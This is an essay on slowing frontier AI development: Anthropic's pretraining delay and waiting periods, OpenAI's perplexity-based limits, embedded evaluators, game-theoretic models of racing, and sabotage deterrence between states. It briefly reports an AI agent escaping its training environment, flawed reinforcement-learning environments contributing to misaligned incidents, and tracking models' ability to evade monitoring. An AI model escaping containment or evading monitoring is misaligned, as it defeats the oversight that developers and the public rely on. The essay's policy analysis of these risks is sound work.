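The September essay proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models. He argued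 that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to work on alignment.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

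Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the January run can start with better methods than a November run would have had. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster than the old one, six weeks without it sets research back by about two and a half days.

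This estimate would be misleading if progress depended mostly on main training runs. If no other work could make up for a late run, the delay would be close to the full six weeks. The estimate also doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be, and making it safer was the delay's main purpose. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it hardly changed the date of superintelligence.

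One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day, so investors didn't seem alarmed (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*).

### Waiting before using a new model

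Amodei also wants a law that would stop companies from using a significantly better model to improve future models during the better model's first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the wait longer. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each model that advances the frontier in this way. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that waits like these would do much more than the training delay if companies observed them throughout a takeoff.

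| Wait for each new model | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the others come from Lifland. Each model has to wait, so the delays add up over several generations. They add up slowly because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 126-day delay is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. At the same ratio, delaying ASI by a year would require a waiting period of almost six months for each model.

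The forecasts are uncertain, and in the figures for the 60–90-day wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company could weaken the rule by releasing many updates internally and arguing that none was significantly better than the last.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits in one useful respect, because the wait matters more as the loop gets faster. A 60-day wait adds about two-thirds to the length of a three-month pass round the loop, but it triples the length of a one-month pass. The previous model also becomes a poorer substitute if each generation improves by a larger margin.

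In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly small. He compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver should stop.

### A limit measured by text prediction

OpenAI said in August that it, too, was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. In September the company paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

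OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't give a figure for that limit or name anyone to check compliance or punish violations.

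They suggest using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always gives the right word fragment a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of this number. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, because better algorithms lower perplexity too. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute.

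Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the idea but saw three drawbacks. The first is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

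凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two problems with limiting pretraining. Companies could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. A limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

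Kaplan would therefore also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover much of what loss leaves out, but they are harder to measure precisely. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace varied widely depending on the method, and a company close to a limit would have good reason to argue for the lowest figure.

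### Inspectors inside the companies

Someone would have to check compliance with any of these limits. Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

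OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

With access to the right records, evaluators like these could check whether Anthropic waited 14 days, or how it used its chips during the six-week delay. They can't order the company to stop. If they find a violation, their main power is to tell others, and redactions can weaken that power, as readers of METR's assessment found. A request to delay publication would also matter more in a fast takeoff.

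The evaluators are also there because the companies agreed to have them. Amodei's proposed law would make such access compulsory for frontier companies. It would also require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and let the government block training, internal use or commercial release. Lifland expects many problems with these powers but supports them because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks to the public.

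### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers here are invented. Being well ahead is worth 10, being level is worth 6 and being behind is worth 2, but a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both slow down, 30 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Multiplying each prize by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these payoffs, with A's first:

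| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 5.4, 5.4 | 1.4, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 1.4 | 3.6, 3.6 |

If B slows down, A gets 7 by racing and 5.4 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 3.6 by racing and 1.4 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same goes for B. So both race and get 3.6 each, although they would get 5.4 each if both slowed down.

If the companies think a catastrophe is more likely, they have more reason to slow down together. When they put the risk at 50 per cent if one company races and 60 per cent if both do, racing against a rival that slows down is worth 5 to a company, less than the 5.4 it gets if both slow down. But if its rival races, a company still does better by racing too, because racing is then worth 2.4 and slowing down is worth 1. Each will therefore slow down only if it trusts the other to do the same.

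This may be roughly where the leading companies were in September. Parekh recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call on the day it appeared, and that two days earlier Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down. Altman told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). But a company that planned to race would also have had reason to say it was open to slowing down.

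Verification helps because a side gains less from cheating if its rival finds out and starts racing too. With the original numbers, a side does better by complying once the chance of early detection is above 47 per cent. If being ahead is worth 20 instead of 10, as it might be when a lead could turn into lasting power, the chance must be above 83 per cent to deter cheating. Inspection therefore has to get better as takeoff approaches.

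A shared limit with penalties can work even without trust. If a company faces a fine worth more than 2.2 for racing, it does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. The US government could impose such fines on American companies, but nobody can impose them on both the United States and China.

Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to use competition to change companies' incentives. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's lead also spurs others to race towards superintelligence, and that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate.

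### Threats against a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose deterrence as a substitute for trust between states. They argue that any state that seeks AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, perhaps by bombing data centres. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

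Suppose sabotage in the game leaves the racer with a payoff of 1 instead of 7. Racing against a slow rival is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage is above 27 per cent. Sabotage deters racing at a lower probability than inspection does because it harms the racer more.

But a rival has to notice the bid in time. Unlike a nuclear launch, an intelligence explosion could be hard to detect, because it could happen inside existing data centres with no change visible by satellite. Companies already use AI to build AI, so no obvious line separates ordinary research from a bid for dominance. A state that mistook research for such a bid could attack and start the kind of war that the threat was meant to prevent. Sabotage also destroys chips more easily than knowledge, since a project can keep copies of its models and methods elsewhere. The threat is most believable against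 large construction projects, which take years and are easy to see.

### What slowing down could cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Slowing down would mean that some people die before a cure that could have saved them arrives. A delay may still be worthwhile for society as a whole. If AI's benefits would otherwise last 50 years at a constant rate, a one-year delay loses 2 per cent of them, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by at least about two percentage points. People who are seriously ill now would bear much more than an equal share of the loss.

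The other objection is that someone less careful would take the lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a company that believes things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if it develops AI quickly, but 60 per cent if a rival does. The commenter argues that such a company would make things worse by stopping alone. That follows if the rival would go just as fast whether or not the company stopped. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they all race. A leader that slows down may also reduce the pressure on those behind it, particularly if they make progress by copying its methods or training on its models' outputs.

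Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano wants a pause that lasts until alignment and security are much better.

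Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long safety research needs. If a year would be enough, the American lead of roughly 6 to 12 months over Chinese models could cover most of it. Lifland thinks the research needs many years, longer than any plausible lead, so his plan depends on a deal with China. Nobody has shown that a year would be enough, which is a strong reason to start negotiating, even for people who think it might be.

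### Before takeoff and during it

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's giant talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. This slowness limits some measures much more than others.

| Measure | Before takeoff | Once takeoff has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Large effect on who has compute, but only after years | Little effect on chips that companies already have |
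| Cap on research compute | Lengthens the timetable, and gives inspectors time to learn to measure use | Still slows the loop, if inspection is already in place |
| Review before release | Can keep dangerous products off the market | Misses research that companies do internally |
| Waiting period | Weeks to a few months of delay | More effect on each pass, especially if an agency can lengthen the wait |
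| Embedded evaluators | Can check commitments and record the normal pace | May be the first outsiders to see an acceleration, but can't stop it |
| International agreement | Could buy years, if countries can verify it | Very hard to negotiate from scratch |
| Threat of sabotage | Could deter large, visible projects | May come too late, and could start a war |
| Order to cut the power | Crude and costly | Very strong while people still control the switches |

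Amodei's point about bacteria is a reason to save most of the slowdown for late in the process, when researchers can learn more from the models. But a government that waits until then to train inspectors, agree on measures and pass laws will probably be too late. These preparations cost far less than a pause, and governments can make them without knowing when takeoff will begin.

The June withdrawal shows that a government can act quickly when it already has the legal power. The equivalent during a takeoff would be an order for a company to stop using a model for AI research, and officials would need someone inside the company to tell them whether it had obeyed.
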